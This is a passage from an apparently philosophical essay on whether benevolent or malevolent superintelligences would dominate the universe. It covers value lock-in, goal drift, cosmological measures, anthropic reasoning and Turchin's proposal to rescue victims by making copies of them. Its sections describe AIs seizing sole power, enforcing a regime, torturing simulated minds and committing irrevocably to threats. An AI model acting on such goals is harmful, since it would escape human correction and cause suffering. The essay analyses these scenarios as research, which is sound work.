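Rivals are the other danger, so the scheme starts with a government that has none. No one is without rivals in a universe of many civilizations, but an AI could still be the only power in its own territory. Two powers could also bind themselves with a treaty that AGIs enforce on both sides, if each can verify what the other's machines will do.

MacAskill adds several mechanisms. A dictator could upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him, then fill the government and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could design later generations to approve of the regime, so they would not need to watch for rebels. People could also edit their own minds, and a zealot might choose to become unable to doubt. Once a civilization has discovered nearly all possible technology, new inventions will no longer threaten whoever is in charge.

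Lock-in could begin before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and then those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The values a civilization spreads through space might therefore be those of whoever held power shortly before it built a superintelligence. Like Althaus and Baumann, MacAskill expects dictators to be cruel more often than other people. If so, the civilizations where lock-in is easiest may also lock in the worst values.

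The constant upheaval of human history doesn't prove that nothing can last. MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that upheaval can end. Better evidence that it will end is that advanced technology might remove several of its past causes, such as the deaths of rulers and the arrival of new weapons.

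Even writers who rely on lock-in are cautious about it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a questioner doubted that present actions could have effects lasting millions of years, and Moorhouse answered that he was not confident of it either but found it plausible enough to plan for. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) is bolder and puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. These sources all discuss humanity, but a claim about the universe depends on whether lock-in is common among civilizations that build superintelligences.

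### Goals that lose their meaning

Even if an AI preserves its goal perfectly, it may no longer know what the goal means. The goal may refer to things in the AI's model of the world, and de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the goal may not be well defined once the AI replaces that model with a better one. He calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the AI must resolve it before it can plan how to achieve its goal.

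Two copies of an AI in different galaxies could keep the same goal but interpret it differently. Suppose the goal is to make people happy, and the copies learn how to split one mind into a thousand slightly different ones, or to run a mind so slowly that one thought takes a century. Each copy then has to decide how many people there are and how happy they are. Checking a backup wouldn't settle this, because the original AI never considered the question.

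A malevolent AI would face the same problem, since it needs to know what counts as a victim. For either AI, a wrong answer would be more likely to lead to indifference than to the opposite goal, because many misreadings of "happy people" describe things with no experience at all and few describe people in agony.

### Distance

An AI that spreads across many galaxies can't supervise itself. If a colony is 100 million light years away, news that its goals have changed takes 100 million years to arrive, and a correction takes at least as long again. The expansion of space will eventually put some colonies out of reach.

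In the scheme that *AGI and Lock-In* describes, each colony can carry its own backups and its own copy of the original AI, which reduces the need for supervision. Random damage is therefore no harder to repair in a distant galaxy than at home. Distance matters more when all of a colony's copies go wrong together or the colony deliberately changes its goals, because nobody nearby will have both the old goals and the power to restore them.

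Gradual redesign is a related danger. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* warns that slight changes to each generation could transform humanity beyond recognition if each change encourages another in the same direction. The same could happen along a chain of colonies if each one designs the next and checks it only against its own values. If every colony kept 99.9% of what its parent valued, the thousandth would keep about 37% of what the first had valued. Checking each colony against the first would prevent this, as long as every colony still wanted to do it.

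### Rivals and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that MacAskill conflates two ways values might stop changing. A single immortal power could take over and forbid change, or long competition could leave only the values best at surviving. He doubts the first because firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Any power that ruled Earth's civilization would also have to compete with grabby aliens in about a billion years, so it could not count on ruling forever.

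The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Programs usually stop working because people change the machines and other programs around them, but a superintelligence that controlled its own hardware could prevent those changes. Firms and nations consist of people who die and disagree, whereas identical copies of an AI would not. But Hanson's point about aliens is hard to dismiss, because backups and internal policing would not protect an AI from a stronger neighbour.

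Whether a neighbour could overturn a locked-in order depends on whether attack or defence is easier between stars. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a group could plausibly hold its star system against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit targets from light years away, while the defender could surround itself with protective dust or threaten to destroy everything worth taking. If this is right, the first owner of a star system could keep it indefinitely, whether that owner is a malevolent AI or a benevolent one.

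If attack is easier than defense, Hanson's second process applies, and territory passes to AIs with whatever values help them win. As in the race to expand, those values would probably leave few resources for anyone's welfare or torment.

### Openness to revision

A benevolent AI might not want its values fixed. It wants other minds to do well, but it could be wrong about which minds can suffer or what is good for them, and locking in its values would make such a mistake permanent. If an AI cared only about its makers and its values were locked in, it could never learn to care about anyone else. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses because they may contain errors we can't yet see.

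Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future has to keep recognizably human values with people who expect a great future to be radically different from humanity today, including in its values. AI builders in the first group would probably lock in more of an AI's values than builders in the second.

A malevolent AI has less reason to stay open to moral arguments. If it wants suffering for its own sake, any argument that might make it kinder threatens that goal. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes rulers who foresee that moral arguments would change their minds, and so arrange never to hear them or commit their resources to their original purpose in advance. Even a ruler who takes no such precautions may never hear an opposing view, since nobody around a dictator can make him justify himself.

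So the benevolent AIs may be the ones that change. A lead that depends on fixed goals would then be least secure where the AIs are most thoughtful. Being open to revising values is different from drifting at random, though. A benevolent AI could fix its procedure for revising its values, or fix one rule, such as never to torture, and leave the rest open. MacAskill counts a recipe for how values may change among the things that can persist. Either approach could still fail. An AI might reason its way to the view that wrongdoers deserve endless punishment, or a rule it can't revise might be badly worded.

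Malevolent AIs also differ in how firmly they would hold on to cruelty. An AI whose goal had its sign reversed would defend that goal as carefully as any other AI would defend its own. A fanatic's AI might be persuadable if its goal is to do what is just and it tortures because it is mistaken about justice, but not if its builder wrote the punishments into the goal itself. An AI that tortures only to support its threats would stop once threats were no longer useful, though it would then be indifferent rather than benevolent. However, if it had irrevocably committed itself to carrying out its threats, it could go on punishing long after it had any reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could let a country make this kind of commitment to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating also hurt the country.

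### A model of drift

A simple model shows how changing values would affect the ratio. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose every AI is either benevolent or malevolent. In each unit of time, a fraction *a* of the benevolent AIs turn malevolent and a fraction *b* of the malevolent ones turn benevolent. If *B* and *M* are the shares of each kind, the shares stop changing when the two flows are equal:

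*aB* = *bM*, so *B*/*M* = *b*/*a*.

The starting ratio doesn't affect this result. If a benevolent AI is twice as likely to turn malevolent in any given period as a malevolent one is to turn benevolent, there will eventually be one benevolent AI for every two malevolent ones, whether the benevolent AIs began with a lead of 99 to 1 or a million to one.

The starting ratio does affect the shares along the way. If *B*₀ is the benevolent share at the start and *B*\* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) is the share in the long run, the share at time *t* is approximately

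*B*(*t*) = *B*\* + (*B*₀ − *B*\*) · e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*).

Suppose 0.2% of benevolent AIs turn malevolent every million years, and 0.1% of malevolent AIs turn benevolent. A lead of 99 to 1 then changes as follows:

| Time since the start | Benevolent to malevolent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 million years | 83 to 1 |
| 10 million years | 33 to 1 |
| 100 million years | 4.5 to 1 |
| 460 million years | about 1 to 1 |
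| 1 billion years | 1 to 1.7 |
| Long run | 1 to 2 |

Even a lead of a million to one would hardly last longer, falling to about 500 to 1 after a million years and 4.8 to 1 after 100 million. For that lead to survive, either malevolent AIs must reform about a million times as readily as benevolent ones go bad, or no more than about one benevolent AI in a million can go bad over the whole period. Random damage could be that rare, as the example of the five copies shows, but it is much less clear that failed revisions of an AI's values would be.

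The rates could also favour benevolence. If malevolent AIs reform at twice the rate at which benevolent ones go bad, the long-run ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of benevolence. That is better than an even start but much worse than a start of 99 to 1. In general, a benevolent lead shrinks if it starts above the long-run ratio, *b*/*a*.

The model leaves out indifference, which is probably where most drifting AIs would end up. Damage to a goal, a misread concept and competition for territory all seem more likely to make an AI stop caring about minds than to reverse its attitude to them. Suppose a fraction *c* of both benevolent and malevolent AIs become indifferent in each unit of time and never change back. Both groups then shrink by the same factor, e^(−*ct*), so this drift doesn't affect the ratio between them. If *c* is 0.1% per million years, about 37% of the AIs are still benevolent or malevolent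 after a billion years, and less than 0.005% are after 10 billion. Benevolent AIs might still outnumber malevolent ones by then, but the two groups together would be a tiny minority.

The two groups might also become indifferent at different rates. If 0.2% of benevolent AIs became indifferent every million years because they stayed open to revising their values, and only 0.1% of malevolent ones did, a 99 to 1 benevolent lead would disappear after about 4.6 billion years, even if no benevolent AI ever turned malevolent. After 10 billion years, malevolent AIs would outnumber benevolent ones by about 220 to 1.

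If all these rates are zero, the starting ratio lasts forever. If AIs fix their goals later, they preserve the ratio that drift has produced by then. In the table, fixing goals after 100 million years would preserve a ratio of 4.5 to 1, while waiting a billion years would preserve a malevolent majority. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a similar objection to MacAskill's argument about humanity. It accepts that events this century could have lasting effects, but argues that narrowing the range of possible futures need not make the future better on average.

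## What can be counted, and what our own existence shows

Every ratio so far has come from a finite number of AIs, but the universe may not be finite. Bostrom (2002) noted in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that the leading cosmological theories of the time imply infinitely many planets, stars and galaxies. If each planet has even a tiny chance of producing each kind of AI, there are almost certainly infinitely many of both, and it is unclear what a ratio of "a million to one" could mean.

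### Infinitely many of both

Suppose there are infinitely many AIs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the multiples of 1,000 are malevolent and all the others are benevolent. The first million AIs include 999,000 benevolent ones and 1,000 malevolent ones, a ratio of 999 to 1, and the ratio stays close to that as we count further.

Mathematicians usually compare infinite sets by pairing their members. If every thousandth AI in an infinite list is malevolent, the first malevolent AI can be paired with the first benevolent one, the second with the second, and so on. Every AI gets exactly one partner, so by this test the two groups are equally large. The same would be true if only one AI in a trillion were malevolent, so pairing doesn't distinguish a small majority from an enormous one.

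Density can distinguish them, but it depends on the order of the list. If we list the same AIs as 1, 1,000, 2, 2,000, 3, 3,000 and so on, half of any long stretch is malevolent. If we put 999 malevolent AIs before each benevolent one, the malevolent AIs outnumber the benevolent ones 999 to 1. Each list contains every AI exactly once. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the cosmologist Alan Guth gives a similar example in which two-thirds of all whole numbers seem to be odd when they are listed in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on.

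In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom argues that infinity also threatens any moral theory that adds up happiness and suffering. If the universe already contains infinite amounts of both, curing a billion people leaves both totals unchanged, and no act seems better than any other. Tarsney and Wilkinson reply in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that under many ways of extending such theories to an infinite universe, someone who can affect only a finite part of it can reason as if only that part existed. This helps a person decide what to do, but it doesn't settle which kind of AI is more common in the universe as a whole.

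### Density in growing volumes

AIs have locations in space, which integers don't, so shuffling them may look like a trick. A more natural method is to pick a point, count the benevolent AIs *B*(*R*) and the malevolent AIs *M*(*R*) within a distance *R*, and see what

*B*(*R*) / *M*(*R*)

approaches as *R* grows. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* relies on finite regions in a similar way. It rejects as meaningless the fraction of all planets that contain life, since both numbers are infinite, but accepts the fraction within one finite region.

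This method assumes that space is much the same everywhere on the largest scales. Otherwise the ratio may never settle on one value. Suppose that benevolent and malevolent AIs hold alternate shells of space around us, each with an outer edge ten times as far away as its inner edge. Each new shell makes up 99.9% of the total volume out to its outer edge, so the ratio keeps swinging between about 1,000 to 1 and 1 to 1,000.

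We have no reason to expect such shells. The observable universe looks uniform on the largest scales, and if the same laws and odds apply everywhere, every sufficiently large region should have about the same ratio. Infinity is then only a minor problem for the claim that benevolent AIs outnumber malevolent ones. But we still have to choose a date at which to count them. In the earlier model of drifting values, a benevolent lead of 99 to 1 eventually became a malevolent lead of 2 to 1, and every region of space could go through the same change.

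### Cutoffs for eternal inflation

Choosing a date is much harder if cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion of space, always continues somewhere. Guth thinks inflation is almost always eternal in this sense. He pictures a region that triples in size in one step. One third of it stops inflating and becomes a pocket universe, like the one we live in. The other two thirds keep inflating. Each is now as large as the original region and goes through the same process, so the number of new pocket universes doubles at every step. After ten steps there are 1,023 pocket universes, 512 of which formed in the last step.

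The pocket universes have no natural order, because observers can disagree about which of two formed first. Physicists therefore adopt a cutoff, a rule that selects a finite set of events to count, and in many cases they then move the cutoff later without limit. They call a rule for turning these counts into probabilities a measure. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, reviews several:

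| Cutoff | What it counts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Events before a set reading on clocks that drift along with space | Makes the observed age of our universe absurdly unlikely |
| Scale factor | Events before space has expanded by a set amount along each clock's path | Becomes ambiguous where the paths cross, as they do around galaxies |
| Causal diamond | Events that can exchange signals with a single path | Depends on where the path starts |
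| Census taker | Events that can send a signal to an observer who lasts forever | Depends on obscure details of the wall around that observer's universe |

Because new pocket universes always outnumber old ones, the choice of cutoff can decide which AIs are in the majority. Suppose every pocket universe eventually produces 1,000 benevolent AIs and one malevolent AI, but the benevolent ones appear ten steps later because their builders take more care. At any late cutoff in Guth's picture, about 1,024 pocket universes have produced their malevolent AI for every one that has produced its benevolent ones. The count is therefore about 1,000 benevolent AIs for every 1,024 malevolent ones, and moving the cutoff later doesn't change that ratio.

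The effect depends on which clock the cutoff uses. Guth calculates that with the proper-time cutoff, the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of about e^(10^37) every second. Civilizations that spent one extra second on safety would then make up almost none of the count. But this cutoff is also the one that conflicts most clearly with observation. According to Freivogel, under this cutoff we should be e^(10^60) times more likely to find ourselves 13 billion years after our big bang than 13.7 billion years after it.

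The scale-factor cutoff has a much milder bias towards youth. According to *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011), the count takes about a Hubble time, roughly 14 billion years, to grow substantially. A delay of a million years would change the ratio of AIs by only about a hundredth of a percent. However, this cutoff is a special case. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) describes a family of similar measures in which those on one side of it favour young regions and those on the other put most life in cold, empty space.

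Other measures don't give extra weight to the growth of space. The causal diamond measure counts only what lies within one region that signals can cross, on the grounds that physicists can't trust their equations for gravity across regions that can never exchange signals. *Physical Theories, Eternal Inflation, and Quantum Universe* (2011) also calculates probabilities from the viewpoint of a single observer, so additional space elsewhere doesn't change them.

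Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Freivogel reports that the causal-diamond cutoff gives the same results as one of the global cutoffs if its path starts in the most stable kind of inflating space. He thought only two or three distinct proposals still agreed with observation, and he warned that new findings could easily rule those out too.

A large share of everything counted also lies close to the cutoff, so many observers reach it before they die. Freivogel shows that either time could end for them, or the resulting probabilities conflict with common sense. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) concludes that some measures obey the ordinary axioms of probability in certain cases, but that all of them seem unacceptable for other reasons. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) states that most approaches lead to similar conclusions,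 but Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still describes the measure problem as unsolved.

Some ratios of benevolent to malevolent AIs are more plausible than others, even though the measure problem is unsolved. If both kinds appear at the same times and in the same sorts of pocket universe, any measure that treats them alike gives the same ratio. The choice of measure matters when AIs' values correlate with something it weights more heavily, such as appearing early. Benevolent AIs probably take longer to build, so this is a concern under measures that strongly favour early appearance, but those are the measures physicists have the best reasons to reject.

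### Weights for quantum branches

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in a different branch of reality. Each branch has an amplitude, whose square gives the probability that an observer would assign to that branch's outcome. Suppose a quantum event has a one-in-a-million chance of reversing the sign in a benevolent AI's goal. Benevolent and malevolent AIs are equally common if we count one branch for each outcome, but benevolent AIs outnumber malevolent ones by 999,999 to 1 if we weight the branches by their squared amplitudes.

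The second method is far more sensible because it matches the statistics of experiments. But using it to count AIs requires the further assumption that a branch with a small amplitude also matters less. Bostrom presents this as one possible reading of amplitudes.

Even with the weights, a rare AI can outweigh common ones if it creates enough minds. Turchin multiplies the number of copies of a person in each branch by the weight of that branch. If the malevolent AI in the example ran a billion copies of someone and the benevolent AI ran one, the tormented copies would together have about 1,000 times the weight of the happy one. He also considers whether a mind might have more weight if its computer used more energy. If so, an AI could increase its share of all experience by building less efficient machines.

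Squared amplitudes determine how much each branch counts, but if space is infinite within a branch, we still need a rule, such as a cutoff, for comparing the AIs there.

### The evidence of ordinary life

As evidence that evil AIs are rare, Turchin notes that most people are not suffering intensely now. If humans are typical observers in a typical world, he argues, evil AIs can't dominate the experience of all observers.

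Turchin's argument uses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as part of. In his example, 100 copies of one person are in closed boxes, and 99 of the boxes are red on the outside and one is green. By this rule, each copy should be 99% confident that his box is red. In a stronger version of the rule, you reason as if drawn from all observer-moments instead of all observers, so a long life counts for more than a short one.

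We can use Bayes' rule to measure the strength of Turchin's evidence. We start with three hypotheses about the share of observers who are in torment and give each the same probability. We then multiply each probability by the chance of finding ourselves outside torment if that hypothesis is true, and divide each product by the sum of all three.

| Share of observers in torment | Starting probability | Chance of being outside torment | Final probability |
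|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33.3% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 99.9% | 66% |

The evidence counts heavily against the worst case, but it favours the mildest case over the middle one by only a factor of two. Turchin seems to accept that he can't exclude a universe where half of all observers are in hell. If the share of observers in torment is small, its size is almost impossible to determine. An ordinary life is about 0.1% more likely if one observer in a billion is in torment than if one in a thousand is, so it can't show whether benevolent AIs outnumber malevolent ones by a thousand to one or a million to one.

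As evidence, humanity is closer to one observation than to eight billion, because people on Earth aren't independent. We all live on a planet that no superintelligence controls, so if one of us is safe from alien torturers, the rest are too. Ten independently chosen observers who were all outside torment would be much stronger evidence, since the middle hypothesis gives that outcome a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

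### Who belongs in the sample

The calculation assumes that the victims are in our reference class. Suppose the class includes only observers calm enough to think about probability. Nobody in agony belongs to it, so you are certain to find yourself outside torment under all three hypotheses, and their probabilities stay the same. Turchin mentions a related objection, that people don't ask this sort of question at random moments.

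There is no agreed rule for how broad the reference class should be. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* reports Bostrom's view that the choice may always be partly subjective, although some choices are clearly worse than others. Excluding minds just because they suffer looks like one of the worse choices. It is less obvious whether the class should include alien minds, animals, or programs that have no information about planets.

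Victims might also be irrelevant because they are somewhere else. *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* gives the example of two people who point at a distant star and wonder whether trillions of intelligent lizards live there. The lizards might be the majority of all observers, but they would live near that star, and the two people don't. Finding that they aren't lizards is therefore no evidence that the lizards don't exist. In the same way, our comfort is little evidence about whether a malevolent AI controls one particular distant galaxy. Turchin's hypothesis is about the share of all observers, wherever they are, so this objection doesn't directly refute his argument, but it does show that the strength of the evidence depends on how we describe the hypothesis.

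Most victims might also live later than we do, since AIs could keep making minds for billions of years after the last biological civilization appears. Some people find it absurd that observers who don't exist yet could affect what we should believe. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, answers with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people each receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 other people each receive one several centuries later. If you have an emerald but don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, since 5,000 people would win that bet and only three would lose.

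The example shows that future people can matter when you don't know your own date. But we do know ours, and we are unsure whether the later group will exist. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the experimenters hand out the 5,000 later emeralds, and you learn that you are one of the first three people. You were certain to be in the first group if the coin cancelled the second, but had only a 3 in 5,003 chance of being in it if the coin didn't. By the self-sampling assumption, you should now be more than 99.9% confident that there will be no later emeralds. Many people think you should still say 50%, because you have learned nothing about the coin.

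### When victims are extra people

The self-indication assumption restores the 50%. It treats your existence as evidence for a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers the hypothesis implies. This favors the version of the emerald experiment with 5,003 people by 5,003 to 3, which exactly cancels the evidence from being early.

The same thing can happen to Turchin's evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary people under every hypothesis, plus 99,000 victims, 1,000 victims or one, so that 99%, 50% or about 0.1% of observers are in torment. The self-sampling assumption gives the same results as before. The self-indication assumption first weights the three hypotheses by their total populations of 100,000, 2,000 and 1,001. Multiplying each population by its share of ordinary people gives 1,000 every time, so all three remain equally likely.

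If the total population is fixed and victims replace ordinary people, the two rules give the same result. So under self-indication, our comfort is evidence against AIs that capture existing people but not against AIs that create new people to torture. A malevolent superintelligence with the energy of a galaxy would probably create most of its victims.

The self-indication assumption has problems of its own. Freivogel, who favours reasoning of this kind, gives a case in which God flips a fair coin and makes one Earth if it lands heads or two distant Earths if it lands tails. He concludes that the probability of a second Earth is 2/3, and notes that philosophers dispute this. With a billion Earths instead of two, the same reasoning would make tails almost certain before anyone had looked for other Earths. If one theory implies infinitely many observers and another implies a finite number, the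 reasoning makes the infinite theory certain.

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong proposed anthropic decision theory, which doesn't require choosing between the two assumptions. Turchin summarizes it as a way to find the best decisions instead of calculating subjective probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the 1,000 ordinary people share their universe with 99,000 victims. Each ordinary person can bet on whether the victims exist, and they all bet the same way because they reason alike. If they care about total winnings, they should treat the two outcomes as equally likely, because 1,000 people win or lose in either case. If they care about the average for everyone, including any victims, a win raises that average only a hundredth as much when the victims exist. They should then bet as if the victims had about a 1% chance of existing.

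The first group's bets match the self-indication assumption and the second group's match the self-sampling assumption, but the two groups may agree completely about the facts. If this approach is right, Turchin's argument may reflect what a person cares about more than how many victims there are.

### Doubts about random sampling

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, point out that it isn't obvious why our being unusual under a theory should count against it, since the theory may still allow for people like us. In the emerald experiment, for instance, three people do get their emeralds early.

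*Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further and denies that reason alone requires us to treat every possible place in the universe as equally likely to be ours. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a certain length depends on whether you choose its endpoints, its midpoint or its distance from the centre at random. "A random observer" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean an equal chance for each person, each observer-moment or each unit of experience, and a malevolent AI that ran a few victims for a trillion years would matter far more under some of these than others.

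Rejecting equal chances altogether is also risky, because physicists use them to test theories. In some cosmologies, random fluctuations in empty space occasionally assemble a brain with false memories of a normal life, called a Boltzmann brain. Freivogel estimates that if our kind of space lasts long enough, about e^(10^123) whole copies of the Earth would form by chance in the region we could ever interact with, compared with about 10^22 planets that form normally. He takes our seeing a universe full of galaxies as evidence against theories in which the chance copies outnumber the normal planets.

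Someone who accepts such a theory and thinks they are equally likely to be any observer with the same evidence would have to conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider favouring normal observers over Boltzmann brains instead. This avoids the sceptical conclusion but creates puzzles about other principles, including the principle that our beliefs should match known chances.

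In an infinite universe, random sampling also depends on the measure. Infinitely many observers can't all have an equal chance of being picked, so "99% of observers" has no meaning until someone chooses a cutoff or some other set of weights. Turchin therefore can't use our ordinary lives to avoid the counting problem.

### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

Checking what else this style of reasoning would prove is one way to test it. Pereira uses the same reasoning to argue that humans will probably never build a superintelligence.

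He starts from a problem with the self-sampling assumption. If other animals are conscious, they vastly outnumber us, and humans aren't typical observers even on Earth. His solution is to weight each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it. A human mind, he suggests, has much more conscious experience than a mouse's, so a random piece of all experience could well be human. He calls this the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption and applies it in three steps:

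1. If anyone creates one superintelligence, many will follow.
2. Those superintelligences would have most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. Human experience should be fairly typical, so superintelligences probably don't have most of it.

He infers that we will probably not create one, and that superintelligence may be rare across the whole universe and beyond.

Pereira considers two objections. The first is that superintelligences might use their computing power to run simulations full of human-level minds, which would make us typical again. He replies that a simulation can't contain more activity than the computer that runs it, so the simulated minds would probably not hold enough of the total experience. The second is that digital computers might not be conscious, as John Searle argued with his thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it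 by following instructions written in English. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, yet brains are conscious. The second objection is stronger than he allows, since his argument depends on superintelligences having experience and not just intelligence. Soares, as we saw, expects almost no misaligned AIs to be conscious.

The argument is suspiciously strong. Suppose you are 90% confident that superintelligences will exist and have a million times as much experience as all other minds combined, and 10% confident that they will never exist. Pereira's rule lowers your confidence in the superintelligences to about nine in a million. You would then need evidence favouring them by more than 100,000 to 1 to return to even odds. Yet the argument includes no evidence of an obstacle to building a superintelligence, and someone who knew nothing about computers could make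 the same argument.

An early human could have argued the same way that there would never be billions of people, and would have been wrong. Pereira could answer, as Leslie would, that most people who reason like this will not be so early, so most of them will be right. That is a fair reply if the goal is to be right as often as possible across history. But people who really are early will still reach the wrong conclusion, and that includes us if superintelligences are coming.

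Pereira's weighting is also hard to justify independently. He introduces it because humans look atypical without it, then uses our typicality as evidence about the future. He acknowledges that it is an open question whether human minds have enough experience to make up for the greater number of animals. The weighting could change Turchin's calculation too, because Turchin imagines evil AIs that enlarge their victims' minds so the victims can feel more pain. A few such victims could count for more than billions of ordinary people.

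Anyone who trusts random sampling enough to rule out a universe full of torment also has to take Pereira's conclusion seriously, and it counts against benevolent AIs as much as malevolent ones. Turchin hopes for superintelligences that fill the universe with rescued and happy minds, but we don't seem to be among those minds either. Suppose that in one universe 98% of observers live in a benevolent AI's paradise, 1% are in torment and 1% have ordinary lives. In another, the figures for paradise and torment are swapped. Someone who notices only that he isn't in torment will strongly favour the first universe. If he also notices that he isn't in paradise, he has no reason to favour either, because an ordinary life has the same 1% chance in both.

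## Whether a benevolent majority could restrain or undo cruelty

Most victims of malevolent AIs would be beyond the reach of any benevolent AI, however large the benevolent majority. The expansion of space cuts off distant galaxies, and nobody knows a way to send help to another pocket universe or quantum branch. Turchin thinks benevolent AIs could still rescue victims from torment by running copies of them. Other writers think AIs that never meet can make deals, and a large group of benevolent AIs might use such deals to get other AIs to cause less suffering.

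### The rescue procedure

Turchin starts with a person in agony in a malevolent AI's simulation. Slightly simplified, the rescue goes like this:

1. A benevolent AI somewhere else creates 1,000 versions of the person's next moment. Each version remembers the agony, but the pain has stopped or greatly eased.
2. The malevolent AI computes its own next moment, in which the agony continues.
3. The person now has 1,001 next moments and can't know which one to expect. By the self-sampling assumption, each is equally likely.
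4. The benevolent AI gives the rescued versions lives that become happier and happier, and merges some of them to save computing power.
5. It does the same again for the version that is still in agony.

If there are *B* rescued continuations and *M* tormented ones, the chance of staying in torment at the next moment is

*M* / (*B* + *M*).

With *B* = 1,000 and *M* = 1, this is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Turchin compares it to the case of a woman who is dying of cancer at midnight. One second later, an AI creates 1,000 copies of her and tells them they are cured. If a copy is as good as the original, she should expect to wake up healthy.

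In an earlier version of the procedure, the benevolent AI copied the moment of agony itself, which would have created 1,000 more people in pain for every victim. Reviewers rejected this, so the copies now begin one moment later.

Since the benevolent AI can't know who the victims are, Turchin suggests that it generate random files, keep those that describe a mind, and rescue any mind that remembers unbearable pain. AIs in different universes would choose their parts of the work at random. Together they would also rescue people who burned to death centuries ago, as well as dinosaurs and aliens. The same procedure would resurrect the dead, since a dead person also lacks a next moment.

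Turchin suggests several ways to reduce the computation needed. The AI could ignore ordinary pain and help only people whose pain would make suicide a rational choice. If someone can bear a pain for two seconds, the AI could copy only one moment every two seconds. It could also make just one copy at each step. Turchin calculates that the person would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being in the original torment after ten steps.

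### Whether a copy continues the person

The procedure can work only if a copy continues the person. Turchin theorizes that one moment follows another in the same life if the later one includes a memory of the earlier one. No physical process has to connect them, so the next moment of someone's life can happen in another universe.

We rely on memory when we think of ourselves as the same people we were yesterday. But in ordinary life, a person remembers breakfast because they ate it. A rescued person would remember the agony because a random generator produced a mind with that memory. The generator would also produce many people who remember tortures that never happened. Anyone who thinks a real memory must come from the event will conclude that the benevolent AI has rescued nobody and has only created happy strangers with false memories.

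Turchin replies that s-risks depend on the same assumption, because if a copy of you isn't you, no AI can bring you back from the dead to torture you. He's right about your own fate, but a malevolent AI could still create new minds and torture them. Their suffering would be just as real if Turchin's theory of identity were wrong, and the rescue would no longer work.

Turchin's rescue also depends on extra copies improving the victim's odds, which they may not do. He recommends a 2018 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as an introduction to the ideas behind the rescue. But in a passage quoted in *Storytime with Rationalist Rabbi Scott Alexander*, a mocking forum post, Alexander suggests that if consciousness is a mathematical object, there may be no such thing as two copies of the same consciousness. A thousand identical rescued minds might then count as one, and the victim's chance of staying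 in torment would be 1 in 2. The benevolent AI could perhaps avoid this by making each copy slightly different.

Turchin is not certain about any of this. He says that a sufferer who allowed for doubts about the philosophy would still give the rescue a 10–50% chance of working, and that many cancer treatments are less likely to work. He doesn't explain where these numbers come from.

### Two ways to count

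Even if a copy does continue the original person, the number of copies doesn't settle what a victim should expect. In the version of the rescue that uses fewer resources, the benevolent AI makes one copy at each step. After ten steps there are ten rescued people and one person still in torment. If the victim is equally likely to become any of the eleven, the chance of still being in torment is 1 in 11. Turchin gets 1 in 1,024 by halving the chance at every step. Both methods treat copies equally, but the first compares everyone who exists at the end, while Turchin's compares the two continuations at each step.

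Merging causes a similar problem. Suppose the benevolent AI makes 1,000 rescued copies and then merges them into one. If the victim's chance of rescue depends on how many copies exist at the end, merging returns it to 1 in 2. If it depends on how many existed at the moment of copying, an AI could change what people should expect by making copies and immediately removing them. Yudkowsky noticed that someone could apparently win a lottery this way, by having many copies of themselves made if their ticket won. Turchin acknowledges that his rescue needs such "anthropic magic" to work.

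### How a malevolent AI could respond

A malevolent AI could make tormented copies of people whom benevolent AIs have already rescued. Turchin says that with a lead of millions to one, the benevolent AIs could win those people back almost immediately.

Suppose both sides use everything they have to compete for the same people, and that a moment lasts one second. If the benevolent side leads by a million to one, a rescued person has about a one-in-a-million chance of torment at each moment, which averages one second of torment every 12 days. If it leads by 900 to 1, as in the invented example of the routes to malevolence, the average is one second every 15 minutes. This is far better than endless torture, but few people would call it paradise.

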